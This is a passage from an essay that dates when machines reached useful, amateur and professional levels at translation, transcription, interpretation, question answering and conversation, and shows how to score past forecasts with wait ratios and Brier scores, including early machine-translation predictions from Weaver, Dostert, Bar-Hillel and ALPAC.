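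Those recordings were fairly clean and the speakers were American. *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) reported that five commercial systems, tested on interviews, had an average error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022 and trained on far more varied audio, came within about a percentage point of professional transcription services on a set of 25 recordings. This only partly answered the objection. WMT used Whisper to transcribe videos for its 2025 test, and speech was the hardest material to translate, probably because of transcription errors. From English to Estonian, the best score was 71.0 on speech and 96.8 on literary text.

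Machines probably reached amateur level at transcription in 2016 or 2017, since an untrained person is unlikely to transcribe better than a professional. They reached professional level on clear recordings between 2017 and 2022. It is still disputed whether they have reached it for noisy rooms, strong accents and overlapping speech.

### Live speech translation

Google tried out a conversation mode in its translation app in 2011, and Microsoft released a preview of Skype Translator at the end of 2014. Travellers and callers could use these tools to get simple messages across, so machines reached the useful level between 2011 and 2015.

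Interpreting for a meeting or a court is much harder. Braun and Singureanu (2026), in *AI, technology and the spoken word*, tested a machine that interpreted between English and Romanian in mock trials. Assessors subtracted points for each error, with more points for more serious ones. From English into Romanian, the machine scored 93.6% when it interpreted while the speaker was talking and 91.1% when it waited for the speaker to finish. From Romanian into English, it scored 87.6%, mostly because it left things out. Professional conference interpreters had scored about 98% in an earlier study.

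The gap looks larger when measured by errors than by accuracy. The machine lost between 6.4 and 12.4 points per hundred words, and the professionals about two, so its weighted error rate was roughly three to seven times as high. Some errors were serious. When a speaker told the judge that the defendant is presumed innocent "unless and until the evidence satisfies you", the Romanian came out as something like "until the evidence pleases you". The comparison is rough, since the professionals had interpreted different speeches in a different setting, and the test covered only one pair of languages.

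The World Health Organization found a larger gap in 2025. Braun and Singureanu report that its staff interpreters and interpreting teachers graded a machine's interpretations of recordings from the 2024 World Health Assembly, using standards based on the United Nations' recruitment exam. The average score was 46%, and only one of 90 segments reached the pass mark of 75%. Delays reached 32 seconds. In every interpretation, the graders also found errors that could embarrass the organisation, any one of which would have failed a candidate in an exam.

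Some developers have claimed parity with human interpreters. Fantinuoli (2026), in *Bridging the Usability Gap*, accepts that some systems reproduce the text almost as faithfully as people do, but argues that high scores create an "accuracy illusion". In his example, a machine interpreting a business meeting gets every name and figure right but runs two turns behind and can't tell what "this proposal" refers to. People interrupt, go back over things and eventually switch to English. A human interpreter would ask the speaker to clarify, but current systems generally give their most likely guess without any sign of doubt.

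Automatic scores can be high despite such failures. In the mock trials, a lawyer said "Thank you. You may read it", and the Romanian translation meant "Thank you. Maybe you read it." A widely used scoring program gave the translation a score of 92.

On this evidence, machines had still not reached professional level in 2026. Comparing them with a bilingual friend or relative who helps out at a clinic would settle whether they had reached amateur level, but no such comparison seems to exist. A relative would probably make many mistakes but could stop and ask what the doctor meant. The cell for amateur level should be marked disputed.

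### Question answering

In 1971, geologists at a conference asked a program called LUNAR questions about moon rocks, and it answered 78% of them. But LUNAR was a demonstration, and few people came to rely on it. For general questions, a better date is 2011, when IBM's Watson beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in February and Apple put Siri, a voice assistant that answered simple factual questions, on its new phones in October.

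#### Winograd schemas

In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a harder test, with questions that a person finds trivial but a machine could not answer by matching words. For example, the machine must say what "it" refers to in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big." The answer is the trophy, but it changes to the suitcase if "big" is replaced with "small". Levesque named such pairs of sentences Winograd schemas after Terry Winograd, who had used a similar example in 1972. They test the same kind of knowledge as Bar-Hillel's sentence about the box in the pen.

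At first the schemas worked as intended. In a 2016 contest that offered a prize for scoring 90%, the best program scored 58%, while guessing would have scored about 45%. In 2019, *WinoGrande*, by Sakaguchi and colleagues, introduced about 44,000 new problems of the same type and reported that a language model trained on them answered 90% of the original 273 schemas correctly, close to the human score. The outcome date for this test is therefore 2019.

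Kocijan and four others, including Levesque's former collaborators Davis and Morgenstern, accepted in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023) that machines had beaten the test, but argued that it had not measured what Levesque wanted. They thought that solving the schemas did not require much common sense, since a system trained on enough text can learn which nouns usually go with which adjectives. Systems that had solved the schemas still made strange mistakes elsewhere, which supports their argument. But a sceptic who had forecast that no machine would solve the schemas soon was still wrong under the sceptic's own test, and a scorer should not replace a test after machines have passed it.

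#### Benchmarks that stopped discriminating

Systems also repeatedly passed the human scores on reading tests. In January 2018, systems from Microsoft and the Chinese company Alibaba passed the human score for exact answers on SQuAD. Researchers released GLUE, a collection of nine language tasks, in 2018, and systems passed its human score in 2019. SuperGLUE, a harder collection, followed in 2019, and systems passed its human score by January 2021. Once a benchmark saturates in this way, researchers can no longer use it to tell which system is better or how far any of them is from a person.

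The human scores on these benchmarks mostly came from paid online workers, so they are a fair standard for amateur level. But a system could score well by matching words, as Jia and Liang showed by adding misleading sentences to SQuAD. That objection is much weaker for GPT-4, released in March 2023, which could answer questions about an unfamiliar text without training on that test, explain its answers and respond to follow-up questions. We therefore date amateur level to between 2018 and 2023, using 2018 for forecasts about scores on a reading test and 2023 for forecasts about a general ability to read.

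The date for professional level is less clear, because that level depends on knowledge and judgement as well as language. In September 2024 OpenAI's o1 outscored experts with doctorates on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions in the experts' own fields. Such a test leaves out much of what a lawyer or doctor does when answering a question, such as finding out what the client really needs to know and admitting when the documents don't settle it. Machines therefore reached professional level on exam questions in 2024, but the date for open-ended questions is disputed.

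### Conversation

Many people chatted with machines for company before ChatGPT. Microsoft launched XiaoIce in China in 2014, and its developers reported that conversations averaged 23 turns. ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, could also help with practical matters. Machines therefore reached the useful level in 2014 for company and in 2022 for conversation on almost any subject.

The natural test for amateur level is whether judges can tell a machine from an ordinary person. In June 2014 a program called Eugene Goostman convinced 10 of 30 judges that it was human, just enough to meet the threshold in Turing's 1950 forecast. It posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy writing in his second language. This gave judges a reason to excuse its mistakes, much as ELIZA's role as a therapist had, so the result is weak evidence of ability.

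Jones and Bergen's 2025 experiment was much more demanding. Participants chatted with a person and a machine side by side for five minutes, then picked which one was the human. The researchers recruited 126 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people through an online research service, and ran 1,023 games. A machine indistinguishable from a person would be picked as the human half the time, so they counted a system as passing if its rate was not significantly below that.

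The models' scores depended heavily on their instructions. Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person 73% of the time when it was told to act like a young, introverted person who used internet slang. With the same persona, Meta's Llama 3.1 scored 56%, which was not reliably different from chance. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 dropped to 36% and Llama to 38%. The models clearly had the language ability in both conditions, so the persona must have changed how human they seemed. A perfect imitation should score 50%, so GPT-4.5's higher score suggests that judges relied on poor cues, such as friendliness or casual spelling.

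Related experiments support this result but also show its limits. In a 2024 study by the same researchers, judges talked to only one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people to be human 67% of the time. Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever*, gave judges more time and better conditions, and a standard language model that passed a simple version of the test failed the tougher one. Weaknesses such as forgetting or self-contradiction may take longer than five minutes to appear.

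The best range for amateur level is 2024 to 2025, for short typed conversations. Longer conversations remain disputed. Spoken ones do too, because the voice systems in *τ-Voice* had trouble with customers in early 2026. Professional level has no agreed test. Customer-service agents, therapists and negotiators all converse for a living, but matching one of them is little evidence that a machine could match the others. No experiment described here shows a machine matching such a professional over a whole working conversation, so the entry is "not shown".

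### When the forecast says "understand"

These dates depend on performance alone. But many forecasters predicted that machines would understand language, and philosophers and linguists disagree about whether performance is enough for understanding.

Turing proposed in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines think with a test of what they can do. People who take this view about understanding point out that we judge one another the same way. A teacher checks whether a pupil has understood a story by asking questions about it, and accepts good answers to a wide range of unexpected questions as sufficient evidence. On this view, the dates when machines achieved question answering and conversation are also the dates when they achieved understanding.

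John Searle rejected that inference in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). He imagined himself locked in a room with a rulebook for handling Chinese characters, which he cannot read. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He uses the rules to match shapes to shapes and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding a word. Since a computer running a program also only handles symbols according to rules, Searle concluded that running the right program is never enough for understanding.

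The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that he would then be running a second mind that he has no access to. Another reply is to connect the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols relate to things in the world. Searle answered that the cameras only supply more symbols.

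Searle's Chinese room argument depends on whether the man's lack of understanding is evidence that the system lacks it too. A rulebook that could answer any question in Chinese would be extremely complicated, and intuitions about a man shuffling paper may not apply to it. No test of behaviour could settle the question, because Searle assumes from the start that the room behaves perfectly.

Bender and Koller (2020) argue more narrowly in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on words cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between words and what a speaker uses them to communicate. In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus listens in, learns the patterns, then cuts the cable and answers in one person's place. It manages small talk, but when the other person writes that a bear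 is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus cannot help because it has never seen a bear or a stick.

Unlike Searle's room, the octopus would eventually reveal that it doesn't understand, so this argument can be tested. Bender and Koller tried the bear request on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got nonsense. Current models give sensible advice. Defenders of the argument can fairly answer that these models were trained on a great deal of text about bears, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. But they then concede that enough text can make up for a lack of experience in many practical situations.

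Experiments that look inside models are also relevant. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. They could read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The network had formed a model of the board from text-like data alone. This shows that a model can learn about something beyond the words it is trained on, but Othello is far simpler than the world, so the result does not show how much language models have learned this way. Many recent models also learn from images, sounds and people's feedback, so Bender and Koller's argument does not directly apply to them.

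Researchers in the field are evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of the 480 surveyed for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael et al., 2022), 51 per cent agreed that it could.

The dispute affects the scoring of fewer forecasts than one might expect. If a forecast says that machines will transcribe or translate, the same date applies under every view. If it says that machines will understand what people ask or tell them, the date depends on the view. On the performance view, the dates for question answering and conversation apply. On Searle's view, every date in those two rows becomes "never", at least for a machine that qualifies only by running a program. On Bender and Koller's view, the dates don't apply to models trained only on text and remain undecided for models with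 other kinds of training. If understanding comes in degrees, as Manning holds, a forecast can be scored only if the forecaster named a degree, and few did.

In the table, "disputed" means informed people disagree about whether machines have reached the level, and "not reached" means the evidence is against it. The last column applies only to forecasts that used the word "understand" or clearly meant understanding.

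| Ability | Useful level | Amateur level | Professional level | If performance is not enough for understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text translation | 1963–1964 for specialists; 1997–2006 for the public | 2016–2018 for major languages | 2024–2025 for some major language pairs, disputed; not reached for Icelandic or Estonian in the 2025 tests | No change |
| Speech transcription | 1990 with pauses between words; 1997 for continuous speech | 2016–2017 | 2017–2022 for clear recordings; disputed for noise, accents and overlapping speech | No change |
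| Live speech translation | 2011–2015 | Disputed | Not reached | No change |
| Question answering | 2011 | 2018 on a reading test; 2023 in general | 2024 for exam questions; disputed for open questions | All three levels: never (Searle); open except for text-only models (Bender and Koller) |
| Conversation | 2014 for company; 2022 in general | 2024–2025 for five typed minutes; disputed for longer or spoken conversations | Not shown; no agreed test | All three levels: never (Searle); open except for text-only models (Bender and Koller) |

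## Calculating a score

The error of a forecast, in years, is the outcome date minus the date the forecaster named. If someone forecast in 1970 that machines would do a task by 1980, and machines first did it in 2000, the error is 20 years. The error is positive when the forecast was too early and negative when it was too late.

An error of 20 years is hard to judge without knowing how far ahead the forecaster was looking. People who believed the 1970 forecast expected to wait 10 years and actually waited 30. Now suppose someone else in 1970 named 2020 for an ability that arrived in 2040. That error is also 20 years, but believers expected to wait 50 years and waited 70, so the forecast was a much better guide. The wait ratio captures the difference:

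wait ratio = (outcome date − date of forecast) / (date named − date of forecast).

The ratio is 30/10, or 3, for the forecast of 1980 and 70/50, or 1.4, for the forecast of 2020. A ratio above 1 means the forecast was too early, and a ratio below 1 means it was too late.

*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), the study Muehlhauser commissioned, used a pass mark based on the same idea. A forecast succeeded if the event happened no more than 30% of the forecast wait before or after the date named. If someone in 1990 named 2000, any year from 1997 to 2003 counted, which means the wait ratio had to be between 0.7 and 1.3.

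The ratio makes most sense if errors grow with the length of the wait. Mullins plotted errors against waits for forecasts of ten years or more and found no such trend, so the error in years is worth reporting as well. The ratio is also unstable for short waits. A forecast made in 1970 for 1971 and met in 1973 has a ratio of 3, although it was only two years out. If the forecaster had actually made it in 1969, the ratio would drop to 2.

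An ordinary average of ratios can be misleading. Ratios of 3 and 1/3 are equally large mistakes in opposite directions, but their average is 1.67, which suggests a bias towards early dates. The median of a large group avoids this problem, as does the geometric mean, which for two ratios is the square root of their product (here, 1). If the forecast or the outcome is a range of dates, the scorer should calculate the ratio at both ends. A 1970 forecast of "1975 to 1980", met in 2000, has a ratio between 3 and 6.

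A ratio can be negative if the ability existed before the forecast. Mullins's collection includes a 1964 forecast that armies would have a light rocket weapon for individual soldiers by 1984. The bazooka had been in service since 1942, so the ratio is −1.1. The researchers suspected that they had misunderstood the forecast, and a misunderstanding is usually the best explanation for a negative ratio.

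### Events that have not happened, and "never"

If machines still could not do the task at the end of 2026, the 1970 forecast of 1980 would have no final ratio. The scorer could record it as "more than 5.6", because 56 years would have passed and the forecast was for 10. A median can still use such entries. If five forecasts have ratios of 0.8, 1.5, 3, more than 4 and more than 5.6, the median is 3, whatever the last two ratios turn out to be.

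Leaving out forecasts of events that have not happened can make optimistic forecasters look pessimistic. Mullins calculated average errors only for events that had happened. For forecasts based on expert opinion, the average error was −6.3 years, meaning that events happened about six years earlier than the experts expected. But that average covered only 19 of 58 forecasts. The other 39 had no fulfilment date, and many of them may have been far too early.

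A similar bias affects forecasts that have not yet come due. In a group of forecasts made in 2016 for 2036, the only ones with a final ratio by 2026 are those whose events have already happened, and all of those ratios are 0.5 or less. A scorer who counts only these will conclude that everyone was too cautious. To avoid this, the scorer can either wait until the whole group comes due or include the unmet forecasts as "more than 0.5".

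Sceptical forecasts have to be scored differently. "Not before 2000" is false if a machine does the task in 1990, and the forecaster was at least ten years too late. It is true if no machine does the task before 2000, even if one does in 2001. "Never" has no date and so no wait ratio. A machine can refute it but waiting cannot prove it, so the scorer can only record it as "refuted in" a certain year or "not yet refuted". Forecasts of "some day" have the opposite problem, because waiting cannot refute them.

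A scorer should count a wrong "never" as one wrong forecast, rather than checking it every ten years and averaging the results. With averaging, someone who said "never" in 1960 about something that happened in 2015 would be right at five checks (1970 to 2010) and wrong at one (2020), and would look like a good forecaster.

Hedged statements such as "by 1980 machines may well be translating novels" are also hard to score, because the forecaster can take credit if the prediction comes true and point to the "may" if it doesn't. According to Open Philanthropy, people use words such as "possibly" and "likely" for hugely varying degrees of confidence, so nobody can check the calibration of forecasts that use them. Mullins excluded forecasts with words like "perhaps", which is safe, but a scorer who did the same with early language forecasts might lose a lot of them.

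A less wasteful approach is to keep the hedged date for the wait ratio, mark it as hedged, and report results with and without such cases. For a probability score, the scorer can try a low and a high reading. If "may well" means 30%, the penalty for a failed forecast is small, and if it means 70%, the penalty is much larger. Whatever she decides, she must count the hedge equally for hits and misses, because it would be unfair to excuse an optimist's failed "may well" and then praise a sceptic's successful "probably not".

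### Probabilities and the Brier score

A forecaster who gives a probability makes the scorer's job easier. Weather forecasters faced this problem early, and Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a solution for forecasts of rain. In its usual modern form, the Brier score for a single forecast is

(*q* − *x*)²,

where *q* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Averaging over many forecasts gives the forecaster's score, from 0 (perfect) to 1 (certain and wrong every time).

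Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to say anything except what they believed. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true chance is *p* but announces *q*. By her own lights, she should expect a score of

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The last term is zero only if *q* equals *p*, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probability she believes. If she believes 70% and says 70%, her expected score is 0.21. If she says 100% instead, it is 0.30, which is worse. This matters for AI forecasts because bold ones attract more attention, and a score that rewarded boldness would add to the incentive to exaggerate.

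A Brier score means little without something to compare it with. In Brier's own example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions and the forecasts scored 0.095. (He added the errors for rain and for no rain, so his published figures are twice as large.) Saying 30% every time would have scored 0.21, so the forecasters clearly had some skill in telling wet occasions from dry ones. A fairer comparison is the 0.22 that someone relying on a long-run figure of 20% would have scored, because nobody knew beforehand that it would rain on 30% of the occasions.

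Always saying 50% scores 0.25, and picking probabilities at random scores about 0.33 on average. Both are easy to beat when most of the events on a list don't happen. If only one in ten does, always saying 10% scores 0.09, so a forecaster who scores 0.15 has done better than always saying 50% but worse than always saying 10%. Open Philanthropy suggests better baselines, such as a poll of educated people taken at the same time, or a straight continuation of the existing trend.

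Both the choice of baseline and the logic of the comparison can go wrong. Mullins compared forecasts with random guesses spread over several decades, which would meet the 30% rule 21% of the time. Nobody who knew anything about a subject would guess like that. Expert opinion succeeded only 17% of the time, but Mullins still concluded that every method beat random guessing, on the grounds that the shortfall was small enough to be due to chance. That shows only that experts might be as good as random guesses, not that they are better.

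To check calibration, which is separate from the overall score, the scorer groups forecasts by stated probability and counts how often the events in each group happened. In a set of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained 7% of the time when forecasters gave a chance below 20%, but only 50% of the time when they gave 80% or more. The forecasters could tell likely rain from unlikely rain, but they were much too confident when they gave high probabilities.

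Good calibration alone proves little, since anyone can achieve it by giving a 50% chance of heads on every coin toss. Measuring it also takes many forecasts. Levermore (2023) scored the 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers on 32 milestones, but the researchers had given only one of them a 90% chance of happening by the date he used. One outcome isn't enough to show whether events they considered 90% likely happen about 90% of the time.

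### When many questions count as few

The number of forecasting questions can be misleading because their outcomes are often linked. The 2016 survey had three milestones for answering questions: simple facts, open-ended factual questions, and questions without definite answers. A single good language model could reach all three, so a researcher's success or failure in foreseeing language models would be counted three times.

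A formula from statistics gives a sense of how much this matters. If *n* outcomes all have the same correlation *r* with one another, their average is about as informative as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent outcomes. Ten questions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth fewer than two. Nobody knows the real correlation between language milestones, but the arrival of one type of system that could translate, summarise, answer questions and chat suggests that it is high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes something similar for newer benchmarks, where scores on computer use and mathematics rise and fall with scores on programming tasks, perhaps because all of them reflect one general capability.

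The choice of weights can change the result. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checked a scenario of rapid AI progress that the same group had published in 2025. It measured the speed of real progress as a percentage of the predicted speed. This is roughly the inverse of the wait ratio, so a speed of 65% corresponds to a wait ratio of about 1.5. A simple average over 15 predictions gave 75%, but seven of the 15 were about computing power. Averaging within each subject first gave a result between 58% and 66%. Grouping related questions this way is sensible for language forecasts too.

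### A worked case: translation in the 2016 survey

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked about a task close to what earlier sections call amateur level. A machine had to translate as well as a person "fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation", for most types of text and most popular languages, including Czech, Chinese and Arabic. The median answers were 3 years for a 10% chance, 7 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%.

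The researchers forecast when the task would be feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore checked the results in February 2023, about 6.5 years after the survey. He reasoned that anything laboratories had shown by then must have been feasible a year earlier, so he compared the results with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey.

No researcher in this group gave a probability for 5.5 years, so the scorer has to estimate one. The simplest way is to draw a straight line between the two nearest answers. Since 5.5 years is five-eighths of the way from 3 years to 7, the probability is five-eighths of the way from 10% to 50%:

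10 + 40 × (5.5 − 3)/(7 − 3) = 35%.

For 10 years, the same method gives 50 + 40 × (10 − 7)/(15 − 7) = 65%.

Levermore rounded down to the nearest probability that the researchers had stated, which gives 10% at 5.5 years and 50% at 10 years. The difference is large:

| Time of check | Method | Probability | Brier score if unmet | Brier score if met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years | Straight line | 35% | 0.1225 | 0.4225 |
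| 5.5 years | Rounding down | 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 10 years | Straight line | 65% | 0.4225 | 0.1225 |
| 10 years | Rounding down | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Levermore acknowledged that rounding down was unfair to the researchers overall, but it helped them on this milestone. He judged that machines had not yet reached it, so the researchers got a score of 0.01, which looks almost perfect. Rounding down also makes the result depend more on the judge. If Levermore had decided that machines had reached this milestone, the average score over all 32 would have risen by 0.025, compared with about 0.009 using straight lines. At 10 years, rounding down makes the score uninformative, because a forecast of 50% gets the same score whatever happens.

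Straight lines are also an assumption. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) instead fitted smooth curves to the researchers' answers in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* A curve of the same type through 3, 7 and 15 years gives almost the same probability at 5.5 years as straight lines do, and about 72% at 10 years, so the choice makes little difference here.

The way the survey asked the question made more difference. Other researchers gave probabilities for 10, 20 and 50 years, and AI Impacts reports that their median for translation within 10 years was 50%, not 65%. Grace and colleagues knew of no clear evidence on which way of asking produced better forecasts, so they combined the answers from both. The result was a 50% chance of amateur-level translation within 8 years, based on answers from 42 researchers.

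The outcome date affects the results most. If Levermore was right that machines had not reached this level, the straight-line score at 5.5 years is 0.1225, about half the score for always saying 50%. But the evidence on translation for major languages suggests that machines reached amateur level between 2016 and 2018. If the task was feasible by 2018, the score is 0.4225, far worse than always saying 50%. The outcome date also changes the wait ratio, which is measured against the median wait of 7 years. The ratio is 2/7, or 0.29, for an outcome date of 2018, which would mean the researchers were much too cautious, and 8/7, or 1.14, for 2024, which would mean they were slightly too optimistic.

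Both dates are defensible. The early tests covered only a few languages and often only single sentences, whereas the survey required most types of text. But Levermore counted only what laboratories had shown publicly, and he said his count of milestones was probably conservative.

By the ten-year point in mid-2026, this disagreement no longer affects the Brier score, because the milestone was met under either date. The straight-line score is 0.1225. But scoring a forecast at a single date can be misleading. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) point out in *Forecasting AI Progress* that a forecaster who gives an event a high chance of happening by 7 July gets a bad score if it happens on 14 July, although the forecast was nearly right. They prefer a full curve, with a probability for every date. However, the curves they fitted assume the event will happen eventually, so they misrepresent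 anyone who thinks it may never happen.

Scoring the forecast at every year from the first to the tenth and averaging the scores reduces the near-miss problem. If the forecast probability rises in a straight line from zero in 2016 to 10% in 2019, the average is 0.39 for an outcome date of 2018 and 0.10 for 2024. The ten checks still test only one forecast about one milestone, and the result depends on how strictly one reads "most types of text".

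## Scoring the translation forecasts and expert panels of 1949 to 1984

### What Weaver promised

Weaver made no dated forecast in his 1949 memorandum. Weaver (1949) wrote in the covering note that he had "one hope only", to prompt somebody with the right techniques and knowledge to do something about the idea. He admitted worrying about the idea's "probable naivete". Hutchins (1999) writes in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* that about 30 acquaintances received the memorandum, far fewer than the 200 given in other accounts.

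The idea came from code-breaking. Weaver (1947) wrote to Wiener that when he looked at an article in Russian, he told himself it was "really written in English" but "coded in some strange symbols". Wartime code-breakers had found that some patterns, such as how often certain combinations of letters occur, depend only partly on the language. According to Scientific American's *Translating Machines?* (1949), this discovery was the basis of Weaver's proposal. However, the approach he thought most promising was to look for structures that all languages share, which he expected to take a "tremendous amount of work" before anyone could start to mechanise translation.

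Weaver claimed only that computers might be able to translate and that somebody should try. He was right, but he gets no credit for timing because he set no deadline by which his claim could have been proved wrong.

### Dostert's three to five years

Léon Dostert, a linguist at Georgetown University who had set up interpreting systems for the Nuremberg trials and the United Nations, gave the first famous date. Hutchins writes in *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* that Dostert went to the 1952 conference at MIT as a sceptic and left convinced that the field needed a public demonstration. He approached Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, and on 7 January 1954 Georgetown and IBM publicly demonstrated an IBM 701 computer translating Russian into English in New York. An operator who knew no Russian typed in sentences, and seconds later the machine printed lines such as "We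 transmit thoughts by means of speech."

The program had a dictionary of 250 words, six rules and a set of just over 60 sentences. The rules worked by matching codes in the dictionary. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean "coal" or "angle". A code in its entry made the computer check the next entry, and the computer chose "coal" if that entry had the code 221 or "angle" if it had 222. In one sentence, the next entry was the ending *-a*, which had the code 222, so the computer chose "angle". Another code for *-a* made the computer go back and check the stem and, as a result, print "of" before "angle". The computer therefore chose between the two meanings without any information about coal or geometry.

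Some people later dismissed the demonstration as rigged. Hutchins judges the chemistry sentences less harshly because they followed a few patterns, so the team could have produced new sentences by adding words. The other sentences mostly relied on dictionary entries specific to them, so the team could not have extended that method. The program also did not have to handle negatives, questions, past tenses or subordinate phrases.

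Dostert's forecast was more careful than its reputation suggests, because he hedged it and limited it to certain subjects and languages. The Christian Science Monitor quoted him as predicting that "five, perhaps three, years hence", the electronic conversion of meaning "in important functional areas of several languages" might well be "an accomplished fact".

Press reports soon left out the limits. The same newspaper reported that IBM and Georgetown expected to have a number of "brains" translating "all languages with equal aplomb and dispatch" within a few years. In the version people usually repeat today, the researchers promised that machine translation would be solved in three to five years. Not every journalist exaggerated. Chemical & Engineering News (1954) described the machine's language work as "just in experimental stages".

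But Dostert deserves some of the blame, because he concluded a great deal from 60 chosen sentences. A year later, he claimed that the experiment had produced "spontaneous, authentic, and clear translation" and had shown no need for people to edit the text before or after.

The score for the careful version depends on what counts as an important functional area. Russian scientific papers surely do, and scientists were using raw machine translations of them by 1963 or 1964. The "several languages" condition was met later. A lenient scorer could date it to 1977 by counting Canada's weather bulletins. For the "solved" version, the natural choices are the dates for amateur-level and professional-level translation in major languages.

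| Version of the 1954 forecast | Outcome date | Wait ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Useful in one area, Russian science | 1963–1964 | 1.8–3.3 |
| Useful in some areas of several languages | 1977 | 4.6–7.7 |
| "Solved", at amateur level | 2016–2018 | 12.4–21.3 |
| "Solved", at professional level | 2024–2025, disputed | 14.0–23.7 |
| "All languages", within five years | Not yet | More than 14.4 |

Dostert was wrong on every reading, but the actual wait was only two or three times as long as he forecast on the most lenient reading, compared with about 14 to 24 times on the popular version. If he meant 30% by "may well", the failed forecast gets a Brier score of 0.09, and if he meant 70%, it gets 0.49. The popular version often omits this hedge, so a scorer who worked from it would treat the forecast as nearly certain and give it a score close to 1.

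In a second, rarely quoted forecast, Dostert told the New York Herald Tribune that in "possibly three to five years" machines would read printed Russian and feed it into the translating computer, so that nobody would have to punch cards. This was wrong too. Ten years later the US Air Force's translation system still depended on typists, because the print reader developed for it had never worked well enough to use.

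Other researchers disliked the publicity and thought the demonstration premature. According to Hutchins, it gave the false impression that good automatic translation was close, and for some years sponsors gave more money and asked fewer questions than they should have. The demonstration also encouraged Soviet researchers, who copied Georgetown's design and demonstrated their own system in early 1956. News of the Soviet work then helped Georgetown get money from the CIA.

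### Bar-Hillel's argument from the pen

The Georgetown system used rules to choose between meanings by checking nearby words and endings. This can work surprisingly often. The Herald Tribune reported that a machine would eventually translate a sentence about a woman who "taxied her plane on the apron" and then went home to do housework. The word "plane" is a good clue that "apron" means the area where aircraft park rather than the garment.

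In Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen", the nearby words don't help a program decide whether "pen" means a writing pen or a playpen, because "box" goes with both about equally well. He argued from this example that high-quality translation sometimes requires facts that are not in the text. People know an unlimited number of such facts, since they can work out new ones, so nobody could list them all for a machine, and nobody knew how to make a program use them intelligently. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic, high-quality translation was "not a reasonable goal, not even for scientific texts". He made a stronger claim about the pen sentence, that no imaginable program would choose the right meaning.

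His argument was about method, so it would have held even if computers had been free. It also ruled out much less than people sometimes suppose, since he had no objection to machines that produced rough drafts for human editors or translations for readers who could tolerate mistakes.

Some colleagues accepted the difficulty Bar-Hillel described but rejected his conclusion. Victor Yngve, who ran the translation project at MIT, wrote in 1964 that the work had "come up against a semantic barrier". He agreed that a machine would have to understand a text to translate it adequately, and said he meant "understand" literally. But he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, though he thought it "anybody's guess" how soon researchers would learn what they needed to know. Other defenders of the research said that Bar-Hillel was asking for more than most human translators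 delivered; a chemist who wants to repeat an experiment, for example, can manage with clumsy English.

Bar-Hillel's claim about the pen was wrong. In 2019, language models solved the Winograd schemas, which test the same sort of knowledge. His general claim was also wrong, if one accepts the evidence that the best systems matched professionals in some major languages in 2024 or 2025. Under the rule for "never", that makes one failed forecast, even though it took 64 years to refute. His 1951 statement that accurate automatic translation was not achievable in the "foreseeable future" was right, provided that the foreseeable future in 1951 did not extend to the 2020s.

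Bar-Hillel was right that translation needs knowledge of the world, but he wrongly assumed that people would have to write it down for the machine fact by fact. Still, someone in 1960 wondering whether to expect professional translation from machines during their career would have done far better to believe Bar-Hillel than Dostert.

### The ALPAC report

In 1964 the agencies that funded most of the American research asked for advice. John Pierce of Bell Labs, who had questioned Minsky in 1961, chaired the committee that advised them, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). Two other members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

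In the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), the committee defined machine translation as producing useful text from a foreign original "without recourse to human translation or editing". It wrote that there had been no such machine translation of general scientific text and that "none is in immediate prospect". It considered sudden success possible but "very unlikely".

The committee doubted that research on language and computers would improve practical translation in the foreseeable future, but unlike Bar-Hillel, it did not argue that fully automatic translation was impossible. It printed Yngve's opinion that such translation would come, and it recommended more of the research for the sake of science.

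Most of the report is about cost and need. The Air Force's machine translations, which people had to edit, cost $36 per thousand words of Russian, compared with $40 for its own translators and $33 for outside contractors. A government service that used freelancers charged only $16 per thousand words of English. It promised 50 pages in 15 days, while the average document took 109 days to pass through the Air Force's system, mostly because of editing and production. In a typical month, the freelance service used only about 300 of its roughly 4,000 contracted translators. The committee saw no reason to spend large sums on mechanising such a small and badly paid trade.

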